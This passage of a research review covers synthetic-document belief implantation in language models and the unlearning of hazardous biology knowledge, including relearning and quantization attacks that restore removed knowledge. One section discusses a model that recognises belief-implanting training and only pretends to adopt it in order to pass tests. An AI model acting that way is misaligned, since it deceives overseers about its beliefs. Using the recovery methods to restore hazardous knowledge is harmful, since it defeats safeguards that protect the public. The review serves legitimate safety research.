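Suresh and Hariharan's edited models kept high scores of the same kind as CounterFact's while writing incoherent text, so the CounterFact scores can't rule out that sort of damage. The penalty also protects only weights that matter for the calibration questions. A weight that matters for refusing a dangerous request, but not for answering exam questions, could have a low F and change freely. FisherEdit also calculates F only once, before the first edit, so the values may become less accurate with each later edit.

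## Can training on documents make a model believe something false?

ROME and similar methods write a single association into a model, but the model often doesn't learn what that association implies. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), researchers instead generate thousands of documents that treat a false claim as common knowledge, then train the model to predict their text. This is closer to how a model learns real facts, from many texts that state a fact, mention it in passing or rely on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply SDF implants such claims, mostly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

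Belief depth is the extent to which a model uses a claim in related tasks, keeps to it under challenge, and represents it like genuine knowledge. A model can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### From an invented world to 40,000 documents

One of their claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure runs as follows:

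1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. It proposes specific documents of each kind and writes them.
3. A language model criticises and revises each document once.
4. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each of the 40,000 documents and add 40,000 ordinary web pages.
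5. They train a LoRA adapter on all 80,000 texts.

For a document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

summed over every token of the document but not over the tag. The loss for the Lyon edit covered one answer to one prompt. This one also covers the oven manuals and safety rules that follow from the claim, so the model practises the consequences along with the claim itself.

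The written description can also settle in advance what else changes, such as whether the Earth's year keeps its length under inverse-cube gravity.

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents mattered. Consistency with the described world and direct support for the claim helped a lot, while realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they did much worse when tested on the claim's consequences. Repeating a claim in new words seems to produce a more superficial edit than showing how it applies in different settings.

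Models usually began to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though implausible claims needed more. Even a rank-one adapter, which changes a matrix in the same form as a ROME edit, implanted claims well after ten passes through the documents, but poorly after one. The small size of ROME's change therefore probably doesn't explain why its edits are shallow, although an adapter usually changes many matrices and ROME changes only one.

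### Why ordinary web pages go in too

Without the web pages and the tag, the trained model brings up the claim where it doesn't belong. One false claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and that an advisory committee had backed it unanimously. Models trained on this claim could mention Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, or work its trial results into advice on writing a novel. The claim doesn't require such mentions, so they count as a side effect even if everything the model says about the drug is consistent with the claim.

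The likely cause is that all the documents share one subject, so a constant bias towards that subject lowers the loss on all of them. The same bias raises the loss on ordinary web pages, so including them in training discourages it. The tag helps further, because the model can learn to write about Relyvrio only after the tag. Slocum and colleagues found that combining the tag with web pages worked best, and a KL penalty on the web pages worked less well than the tag. Even with both the tag and the web pages, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

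The researchers also told models that something the models had recently learned was false, and asked what it was. Models trained without the safeguards sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when told that the new information was true. Their answers therefore reflected how readily the subject came up rather than any doubt about it.

### Twenty-four claims and three methods

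The study used 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility. The cut-off is the date at which a model's original training text ends.

| Grade | Claims | Example | Conflict with what the model had learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
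| Before the cut-off | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one event |
| After the cut-off | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariffs within days | None |

The researchers compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence edits. A second model judged whether each reply matched the false version or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous replies.

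AlphaEdit did badly on nearly everything, often storing one detail without the rest. This is partly because the claims don't suit the method, which needs a compact subject to use as its key. "The amendment" is too vague to link the details of the Kansas vote, while a longer phrase fills the key with information about the rest of the sentence. More rewordings of each edit didn't help. The result is good evidence against using AlphaEdit to implant a story with many parts, but weaker evidence about a fact like the capital of France.

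### Putting the claim to use

Three tests checked whether a model would use a claim that the question didn't mention. For the cake claim, one test used practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Another used questions about a direct consequence, such as safety rules for commercial kitchens. The third used rough estimates of a less direct consequence, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature.

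Both SDF and prompting did well on these tests, though less well on practical tasks with egregious claims. The effects could extend to distantly related questions. For example, models trained on inverse-cube gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Although the documents were all in English, the models answered in line with the claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. By contrast, the weight edits that Qin and colleagues studied carried over poorly between English and Chinese.

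Some of this spread may be shallower than the scores indicate. Another invented claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked a model trained on this claim to estimate the tuition income of certain finance programmes. The model cited the invented research as a reason for demand, but it calculated the estimate by multiplying 14 programmes by 68 students by the annual fee, without using the claim in any step. A judge could fairly mark such a reply as fitting the invented world, even though the model only mentioned the claim.

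Documents also seem less effective at changing attitudes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment shifted on closely related questions but not on more distant ones, and their behaviour on practical tasks stayed the same. In the same study, training on political opinions stated in conversations did affect a later task that measured gender bias. The finding about documents is consistent with the cake result, because a belief about oven temperature determines what number a programmer writes, while a gloomier view of the gig economy rarely determines what to do next.

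### Under challenge

When researchers told models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, prompted models often went back to the truth, but models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) barely changed their answers on most claims. When asked to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, SDF models usually missed it unless it was egregious. Using larger models or longer reasoning did not reliably weaken the implanted claims.

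The models also had to defend their claims over four rounds against Claude 4 Sonnet. A model trained to say that the Kansas amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%, maintained this throughout, while a prompted model eventually admitted that its account was inconsistent. Claude's challenge was not very strong, though. In the published exchange, it argued that a win that narrow could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, but never mentioned that voters had actually rejected the amendment.

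Direct evidence worked much better. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version, the SDF models' belief in the false version dropped sharply. But unedited models' belief in the true version dropped about as easily when the search returned the false one, so the result is better evidence about how models treat search results than about the implanted claims. The drop is still a practical problem for anyone who wants an implanted belief to last in a system that can browse the web.

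Claims that contradict basic knowledge were brittle even without new evidence. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text stating the law, it correctly called the law false. The training added a second law of gravity without removing the first, and which one the model used depended on how the request was worded. The change went deeper than a memorised reply, because the false law affected calculations, but it wasn't a coherent change of belief. Egregious claims also did badly when the model saw full descriptions of a world where the claim was true and a world where it was false, and had to choose the likelier one.

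Training tended to work better for false claims that the original model already considered more likely. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false options. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success much less well.

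### What the internal activity shows

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the implanted claims, then applied it to those claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false version of a claim as true and the true version as false. SDF usually achieved this, except with the most egregious claims. But prompting did too, even though the model abandoned prompted claims when challenged, so passing this probe is weak evidence that a belief is deeply held.

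In a stricter test, researchers checked whether any single direction in the model's activity could expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which it had received no such training. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false on 59 of the topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the cut-off and three of the five about events before it. For the falsehoods it missed, the model's activity resembled that for genuine knowledge, at least as far as a linear probe could detect.

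The implanted true claims were meant to stop the probe from simply detecting material from synthetic documents. Without them, the probe caught more of the false events from before the cut-off. However, the probe may pick out a claim that the model does not reject. Its direction partly matched features for hypothetical scenarios and for normal or expected things. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected their tone.

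### Mathematics that depends on location

Even if a model doesn't fully believe a claim that contradicts basic knowledge, training on that claim could still disturb related knowledge. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this with three claims, including that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. Slocum and colleagues used a version in which 2 + 2 gives different answers in different places and π varies between 3.14 and 3.17. This is the closest of these experiments to forcing a model to accept that 222 + 222 = 555.

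The study used a probe that needs only two averages. Let μ₁ be a model's average activity on true statements and μ₀ its average on false ones. For a new statement with activity x, the probe's estimate that it is true is

p = σ((μ₁ − μ₀) · x),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The statements behind the averages were simple translations, such as that the Spanish word "y" means "and". The study then applied the probe to 40 easy statements, including that the Great Wall of China is in China and that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The table gives the average estimates for Llama 3 8B after different kinds of training. Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the figures beside them because of rounding.

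| Training texts | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 40,000 on false cake baking | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 60,000 on an invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| 80,000 on location-dependent mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 80,000 travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 80,000 helpful conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
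| 80,000 ordinary maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Training on the false mathematics cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.67, the largest fall of all. The study attributes such losses to false facts in particular, since the dialogues and conversations did not change the gap. But true mathematics also cut it, to 0.75. If training on any mathematics lowers the gap by about 0.13, only 0.08 of the 0.21 fall is due to the falsehood.

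Other details also make it doubtful that the documents' falsehood caused the loss of separation. The loss grew with the number of false documents but didn't depend on how absurd the claims were. Before any training, the probe already put the dwarf planet's discovery at 0.85, yet training on that claim reduced separation more than training on the one about cakes, which started at 0.09. The smaller Llama 3 3B also lost separation, from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79, but there false statements came to look less false, while in the 8B model true statements came to look less true. The most useful extra run would train the model on 80,000 documents in the same style that describe ordinary arithmetic correctly.

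The mathematical claim also shifted the probe's estimates for related statements in the intended direction. In the 8B model, the estimate for the claim itself rose from 0.40 to 0.94. Estimates for statements that the claim makes more likely rose by 0.16 on average, and those for their negations fell by 0.26. With the other two claims, the estimates for related statements in that model fell slightly instead of rising. Estimates for unrelated statements stayed fairly stable in the 8B model but shifted in the 3B model.

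These readings are rough. Before training, the probe put the 3B model's belief that mathematics depends on location at 0.68, which seems implausible. A probe built from Spanish vocabulary may not work very well on statements about the nature of mathematics. The study also reports no arithmetic scores, so we can't tell whether the trained models got worse at adding. Training could make true and false statements harder to distinguish with a probe without affecting the model's sums.

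### Traces in unrelated text

Narrow training can change a model's internal activity even on text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random texts through models before and after such training and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens:

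δⱼ = average of (activity after − activity before) at token j.

The researchers studied 33 trained models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false claims from synthetic documents, and the others had learned, for example, to give risky financial advice or to keep a word secret in a guessing game. When the researchers translated δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training. For a model trained on the cake claim, these words included "Culinary". When the researchers added a multiple of δ to that model's activity while it was writing a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote baking instructions instead.

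Using these traces and up to five exchanges with the models, another AI model, GPT-5, identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. With 50 exchanges but no access to the internal activity, it did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, with the same cause that may make a model keep mentioning Relyvrio. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained model's activity that lay along δ with the original model's. Predictions of the synthetic documents got worse in all three models. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, so the lean towards the subject had been making those predictions somewhat worse. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was small, and no larger than the effect of making the same replacement along a comparison direction.

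Adding one ordinary web page for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers the AI investigator mostly failed. In Llama 3.2 1B, though, the web pages also weakened the false belief. Ordinary chat-assistant training left almost no readable trace, so the traces seem to come from training on narrow material. A locality test could easily miss them, because a model can give the same answer to an unrelated question while its internal activity leans towards cakes. The same overfitting might also have contributed to the loss of separation between true and false, since ordinary web pages don't appear in the description of that training.

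### Belief or playing along

A model aware of its situation could recognise the documents as an attempt to change its mind, keep its old view, and give the answers its developers seemed to want. It might then pass every behavioural test described here. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking an implanted belief is essentially the same problem as checking any of a model's other beliefs, and that role-play and sensitivity to context can mislead researchers in both cases.

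Slocum and colleagues tested simple versions of this worry. They first trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining SDF, and false claims taught afterwards took hold just as well. In another test, they began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Llama could point out the notice when asked, but the training still implanted all but the egregious claims about as strongly as before. So recognising a document as fake doesn't by itself stop a model from learning its content.

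The researchers also trained models on conversations whose system prompt listed the false facts, called them false, and told the model to act as though they were true. These models, by contrast, stopped acting as though the claims were true once the researchers removed the prompt. This suggests that a model could keep its beliefs through training if it treated the training as a performance, although here that took an explicit instruction to pretend.

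To tell belief from pretence, the researchers also set up situations in which the false answer would cause real harm. Models that were only pretending often dropped the claim, while SDF models kept asserting the subtle claims and those about events before the cut-off. This test works only if the model prioritizes avoiding harm over staying in role. A model that prioritized passing the test would be harder to detect.

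*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used SDF to change what models believed, then searched the written reasoning in about 80,000 samples for signs that a model suspected the information had been planted to test it. Many of the flagged samples were false alarms, and the researchers didn't check how many real cases the search had missed. The search also couldn't find doubts that a model hadn't written down. Introspection adapters, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning rather than its private doubts.

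A harder test would train the model to use any information it has about which claims are false. Researchers could implant 100 false claims, train the model itself to separate 50 of them from true statements, and test whether it can then identify the other 50. If it can, it has kept some way of distinguishing the implanted claims from true ones, regardless of its answers in ordinary conversation. The strict probe used by Slocum and colleagues is a simple version of this test, and it distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements.

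## Can knowledge be removed without damaging what lies near it?

Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn the virology that would help someone make a virus more dangerous, but keep the biology that a student or a nurse needs. The two overlap heavily. Knowing how a virus enters a cell is useful for designing vaccines as well as for misuse, and no list of facts separates the two subjects.

Much of the research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Researchers usually also report scores on MMLU, a broad exam, to check whether unlearning has damaged the model's other knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's project web page, also titled *The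 WMDP Benchmark*, reported that an early unlearning method cut WMDP scores to chance and left MMLU scores nearly unchanged. Later tests found damage that MMLU misses and hazardous knowledge that had survived unlearning.

### Three ways to train a model to forget

Most methods minimise a weighted sum, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give in a slightly longer form:

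J = λ₁ L_forget + λ₂ L_retain.

L_forget falls as the model gets worse at the hazardous virology, and L_retain rises if the model gets worse at the material it should keep. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. The forget terms below follow *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). π(x) is the probability the model now gives a text x, and π₀(x) is the probability it gave x before unlearning.

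**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training, so that the hazardous texts become less likely:

L_forget = mean over the forget set of log π(x).

The forget term, log π(x), has no lower bound. It is −4.6 when π(x) is 0.01 and −9.2 when π(x) is 0.0001, so training keeps lowering π(x) long after the model has stopped producing the text. The usual retain term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, −log π(x), and the combination of the two terms is called gradient difference. A KL penalty on the retain set can serve the same purpose as the usual retain term.

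**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. With r = π(x)/π₀(x), its forget term simplifies to

L_forget = (2/β) × mean over the forget set of log(1 + r^β),

where β is a setting. Differentiating this shows that NPO pushes each text down 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as hard as gradient ascent does. The factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it has dropped to about 0.02 by the time the text is a hundred times less likely than before. NPO can use the same retain terms as gradient ascent.

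**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) works on the internal activity at one layer. If h(t) is the model's vector for token t, and h₀(t) the original model's vector, then

L_forget = mean over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

L_retain = mean over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

Here u is a random direction and c a large number. Hazardous text therefore produces a vector that the later layers can't use, while other text should produce the same vector as before. Neither term sets a target for text that mixes the two.

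### Damage to ordinary biology

Much of the damage shows up in texts that mix hazardous and harmless material. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods at similar levels of forgetting. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU questions that came directly after a hazardous question but still had harmless correct answers. The model is Zephyr-7B, and all figures are percentages.

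| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| Gradient difference | 27.6 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

Gradient ascent without a retain term destroyed nearly all of the model's abilities. RMU looks almost harmless on plain MMLU, where it lowered the score by 1.6 points, but accuracy fell most of the way to chance when a hazardous question came first. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but it replied "This is a saaaa" when the question had an introduction that mentioned biosecurity.

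The model retained the fact about chlorophyll, since it answered the plain question, but RMU had stopped it from using that fact when certain other terms appeared in the prompt. The distinction would hardly matter to a nurse who mentions a dangerous virus while asking about a vaccine, because the answer could be wrong in either case.

Ling and colleagues' own method, RA², moves the vectors for hazardous text towards nearby vectors that ordinary text produces, instead of towards a random point. To check that the direction mattered, they reversed it and kept the rest of the method. The hazardous biology score stayed at about 29% and MMLU at about 57%, but the score after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Two edits can score about the same on the two standard tests and still differ by 19 points on questions close to the removed subject. Removing the retain term lowered MMLU to 26.8%.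 Reducing it to about a third of its usual weight left MMLU at 55.3% but lowered the score after a hazardous question to 29.3%.

RA² still lowered the score on that last test by about a quarter. It did worse on Qwen3-8B, where it lowered the MMLU score from 72.9% to 66.6%, though RMU lowered it further, to 57.3%.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the damage reaches, using 352,961 questions generated from Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from 584 topics in the biology part of WMDP. For influenza B, nearby articles cover other flu viruses, more distant ones cover herd immunity or DNA sequencing, and the most distant are unrelated. The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Every method did the most damage close to the target, and accuracy mostly recovered with distance, except with gradient difference and one other method, where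 it stayed low throughout.

The pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model. One method, which trains a model to imitate another that lacks the knowledge, produced nearly the same curve in four model families. If the damage came mainly from the particular way each model linked its knowledge of different biology topics, the curves should have differed more. But the families may have learned similar links from similar text.

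Rinberg and colleagues also found that unlearned models did much better on close neighbours of the WMDP questions than on the questions themselves. They conclude that unlearning suppresses particular wordings and leaves the concept in place. That may be right, but two features of the test could explain part of the gap. First, WMDP questions are specialised, like the research papers that typically make up the forget set, whereas the neighbouring questions were generated from Wikipedia articles, which contain many facts the developer would want to keep. Second, the right answer was C for 44.1% of the generated questions, so an unlearned model that always chose C would score well above the 25% expected from guessing.

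The forget set may not cover the subject. *SHRED* (2026) searched WMDP's forget documents for long keywords from the correct answers. At least one keyword appeared for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. If a method removed exactly what the model learned from those documents, the model could still answer many of the questions. To lower accuracy to 25%, a method also has to damage knowledge that the model learned elsewhere.

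### Answers that come back

A score of 25% shows that the model no longer picks the right answer when asked in the usual way. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that simple changes to the prompt could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. More demanding tests change the model itself and measure how much of the knowledge returns.

One way to test whether unlearning removed a set of facts is to train the model further on 80% of them and then ask about the other 20%. The two groups share as little information as possible, so a higher score on the second group after this training suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. Xiao and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 65.1% on MMLU before unlearning.

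| Method | Subject | Before (%) | After removal (%) | After further training (%) | MMLU after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU with CIR | Biology | 64.0 | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 |
| RMU | Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

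Most of the knowledge removed by RMU came back. RMU also lowered MMLU scores by almost 20 points in the biology test, far more than it did on Zephyr, so its side effects vary a lot with the model and settings.

The other rows use more selective methods. MLP Breaking makes the MLP layers' outputs on hazardous text differ from the original outputs. CIR, from Sondej and Yang's *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), removes the directions that most texts share from each weight update. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), proposed by Xiao and colleagues, removes the same kind of shared direction from the activity before calculating the loss.

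Their explanation is that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions in which a model's activity varies most. Many texts use those directions, so almost any further training pulls them back. In a simplified model, the share of a change that T steps of training undo is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance in that direction and c a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a widely shared direction, training undoes 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes only 3%.

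If that is right, removing knowledge more thoroughly need not cause more damage. Other subjects use the shared directions, so leaving those directions alone should make removal more thorough and limit the damage. With the combination in the last row, further training recovered only 5.7 points, and the MMLU score fell by 0.4 points. The gains are uneven, though. Sondej and Yang report that CIR was 30 times as robust as earlier methods while raising the loss on ordinary text by at most 0.1%, but adding CIR to RMU in the biology test lowered the score after further training by only 2.2 points. Neither paper's general scores measure how the edited models handle harmless questions close to hazardous ones, which RMU handled badly.

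Removed knowledge can also return after further training on unrelated material. In a LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, WMDP accuracy rose for five of six unlearning methods after training on school maths problems. The post warns that such scores exaggerate recovery, since a model can pick the right option without being able to write a sensible answer.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of later training text can matter more than its subject in bringing back unlearned knowledge. The model in the study had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of the authors, including their full names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on other facts about the same ten authors brought back none of the names, even though the training text contained them. Training on questions that asked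 for the full names of different authors quickly brought the forgotten names back. Gradient ascent seems to have disabled a way of answering that all the name questions shared, while leaving the names stored in the model. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the removal last longer and reduced the damage to other abilities.

Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and this can accidentally undo unlearning. A retain term encourages small weight changes, which rounding can erase. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that models unlearned with a retain term kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average before rounding to four bits, and 83% afterwards. This doesn't happen with every method. Ling and colleagues' RA² model still scored between 29% and 30%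 on hazardous biology at both levels of compression they tried.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that compression brought back very little private data. Their case is a useful comparison for the virology example because private details barely depend on each other; one person's postcode doesn't reveal another's. If overlap between facts were the main obstacle to removal, invented postcodes should have been easy to erase. Yet after gradient ascent with a KL penalty, up to 97% of them could still be recovered from the model's output probabilities, even though it answered direct questions with nonsense. Training had made the correct characters so unlikely that their low probabilities identified them. The training objective causes this failure, which would occur even if the model stored every fact separately.

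In another kind of test, Sharma and Trivedi (*Representational Inertia*, 2026) replaced the activity at one layer of three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B with the original model's activity on the same question. In the RMU version, a replacement at layer 6 returned accuracy on 100 hazardous biology questions to its original level, even though two of the three layers that RMU had changed still ran after the replacement. In the version unlearned with a method related to NPO, which had trained the whole network, the replacement had to be at layers 11–13. MMLU scores hardly changed.

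The restored activity may carry the answer with it, so this recovery is weaker evidence than it seems that the knowledge remained. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a model that had never seen the facts in question. The model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own, mostly by guessing from context, and all of them when given another model's activity. Recovery of this kind therefore shows that the later layers can still read out an answer, and a model that had never learned the virology would pass the same test. Sharma and Trivedi acknowledge this problem. They also recovered part of the lost accuracy using only information from the unlearned model, which is better evidence that some knowledge remained.

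### An edit that took arithmetic with it

In these experiments the developer chooses what to remove. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead removed memorised text in general, without a forget set (examples of what to remove), and then looked at which skills the model also lost.

The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in some direction. A memorised passage depends on exact weights, so its loss is sharply curved, but each passage is sensitive to a different direction. Averaged over many texts, memorised material therefore lies in the flat directions, while mechanisms shared across texts lie in the curved ones. In an invented example, a direction with curvature 1,000 for one text in 10,000 and none for the rest has an average of 0.1, while a direction with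 curvature 1 for every text has an average of 1.

For each pair of directions, one in a layer's input and one in its output, they estimated the average curvature as

λᵢ × μⱼ,

where μⱼ measures the strength of the activity in the input direction and λᵢ the strength of the gradients in the output direction. They kept the pairs with the highest values until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest from three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept.

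| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the edit lowered the maths score from 23.4% to 15.8% but barely changed the computer science score, which went from 26.1% to 26.3%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The edit therefore removed more than half of the model's margin over guessing in maths.

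The loss shows in one word problem, where the edited model could still plan the solution but got the last sum wrong. The problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and got 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260.

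In this model, exact calculation is at least partly separable from the reasoning around it. This fits the bag-of-heuristics picture better than the picture of arithmetic as part of one coherent core. But the edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text and hurt its recall of rare facts. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value, while recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed.

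Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that it may calculate them with precise directions that few other tasks use. In either case, someone trying to change the model's answer to 222 + 222 would have something fairly local to edit. But neither explanation shows that the model would still get other sums right, since this edit damaged arithmetic as a whole.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

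A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous virology in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

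This result matters for the argument about entangled knowledge because a model can evidently lack most of the hazardous material and still be good at other things. It is hard, however, to produce such a model from one that has already learned both.

Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The main drawback is that the developer must choose the subject before training, and train again if the choice turns out to be wrong. A filter also discards some harmless papers, and scores on unrelated subjects don't measure how this affects the model's knowledge of ordinary virology. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering gives little protection if a model can search for the missing text.

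Gradient routing keeps the text but controls where the model learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each weight's update by a mask m that depends on the text:

change in w = −η × m(x) × gradient of the loss on x,

where η is the learning rate. For virology text, m can be zero everywhere except in a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, deleting that part made virology text harder to predict, including words that the researchers had not marked for routing. The reserved part had apparently attracted related material, which would help a developer who can't label every hazardous sentence. Deletion also made other text slightly harder to predict, and as with filtering, the developer has to pick the subject before training.

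Distillation can start from a finished model. After unlearning is applied to that model, a new network, the student, learns to copy its outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, reasoned that if unlearning only hides knowledge, the student will copy the behaviour without acquiring the hidden knowledge. Students were much harder to retrain on the missing material. A variant that needs less compute starts the student as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise makes the removal more durable but requires more training to repair the damage. In the researchers' tests, this variant matched the durability of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels on only 0.01% of the original training data.

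In one test, the method removed multiplication and division from a small model but kept addition and subtraction. So some whole operations can be removed without losing others, at least in a small model, which the curvature study could not show. But the method rebuilds most of the network to remove one skill, and for a large model, 60% of the compute needed for training is a lot to use on such a narrow edit.

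### Is it unlearning?

Researchers disagree about whether most of these methods count as unlearning. Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning strictly, as producing the same distribution of models as retraining without the data to be forgotten. They use "behavioural suppression" for anything that blocks an output but may leave its source recoverable.

Researchers can test the strict standard with invented facts, because they can train a model that never saw them. Kim and colleagues compared unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with such a model, using a statistical test whose result is near 0 when the two are easy to tell apart. The unlearning method NPO scored 0.81 after removing 1% of the invented authors, but 0.00 after removing 10%. TULIP, which picks a separate layer for each answer it removes, scored 0.97 and 0.72 in the same two cases. So some methods come close to real forgetting on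 small, artificial sets, but they do less well as the set grows.

Models trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge often seem to be declining to answer rather than lacking the knowledge. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to WMDP's biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. A model that had never studied the subject might choose it too, so these figures don't show whether the knowledge was removed or the model is declining to answer. Knowledge also returns after further training, and the two findings together help explain why some researchers would class RMU as a robust form of refusal.

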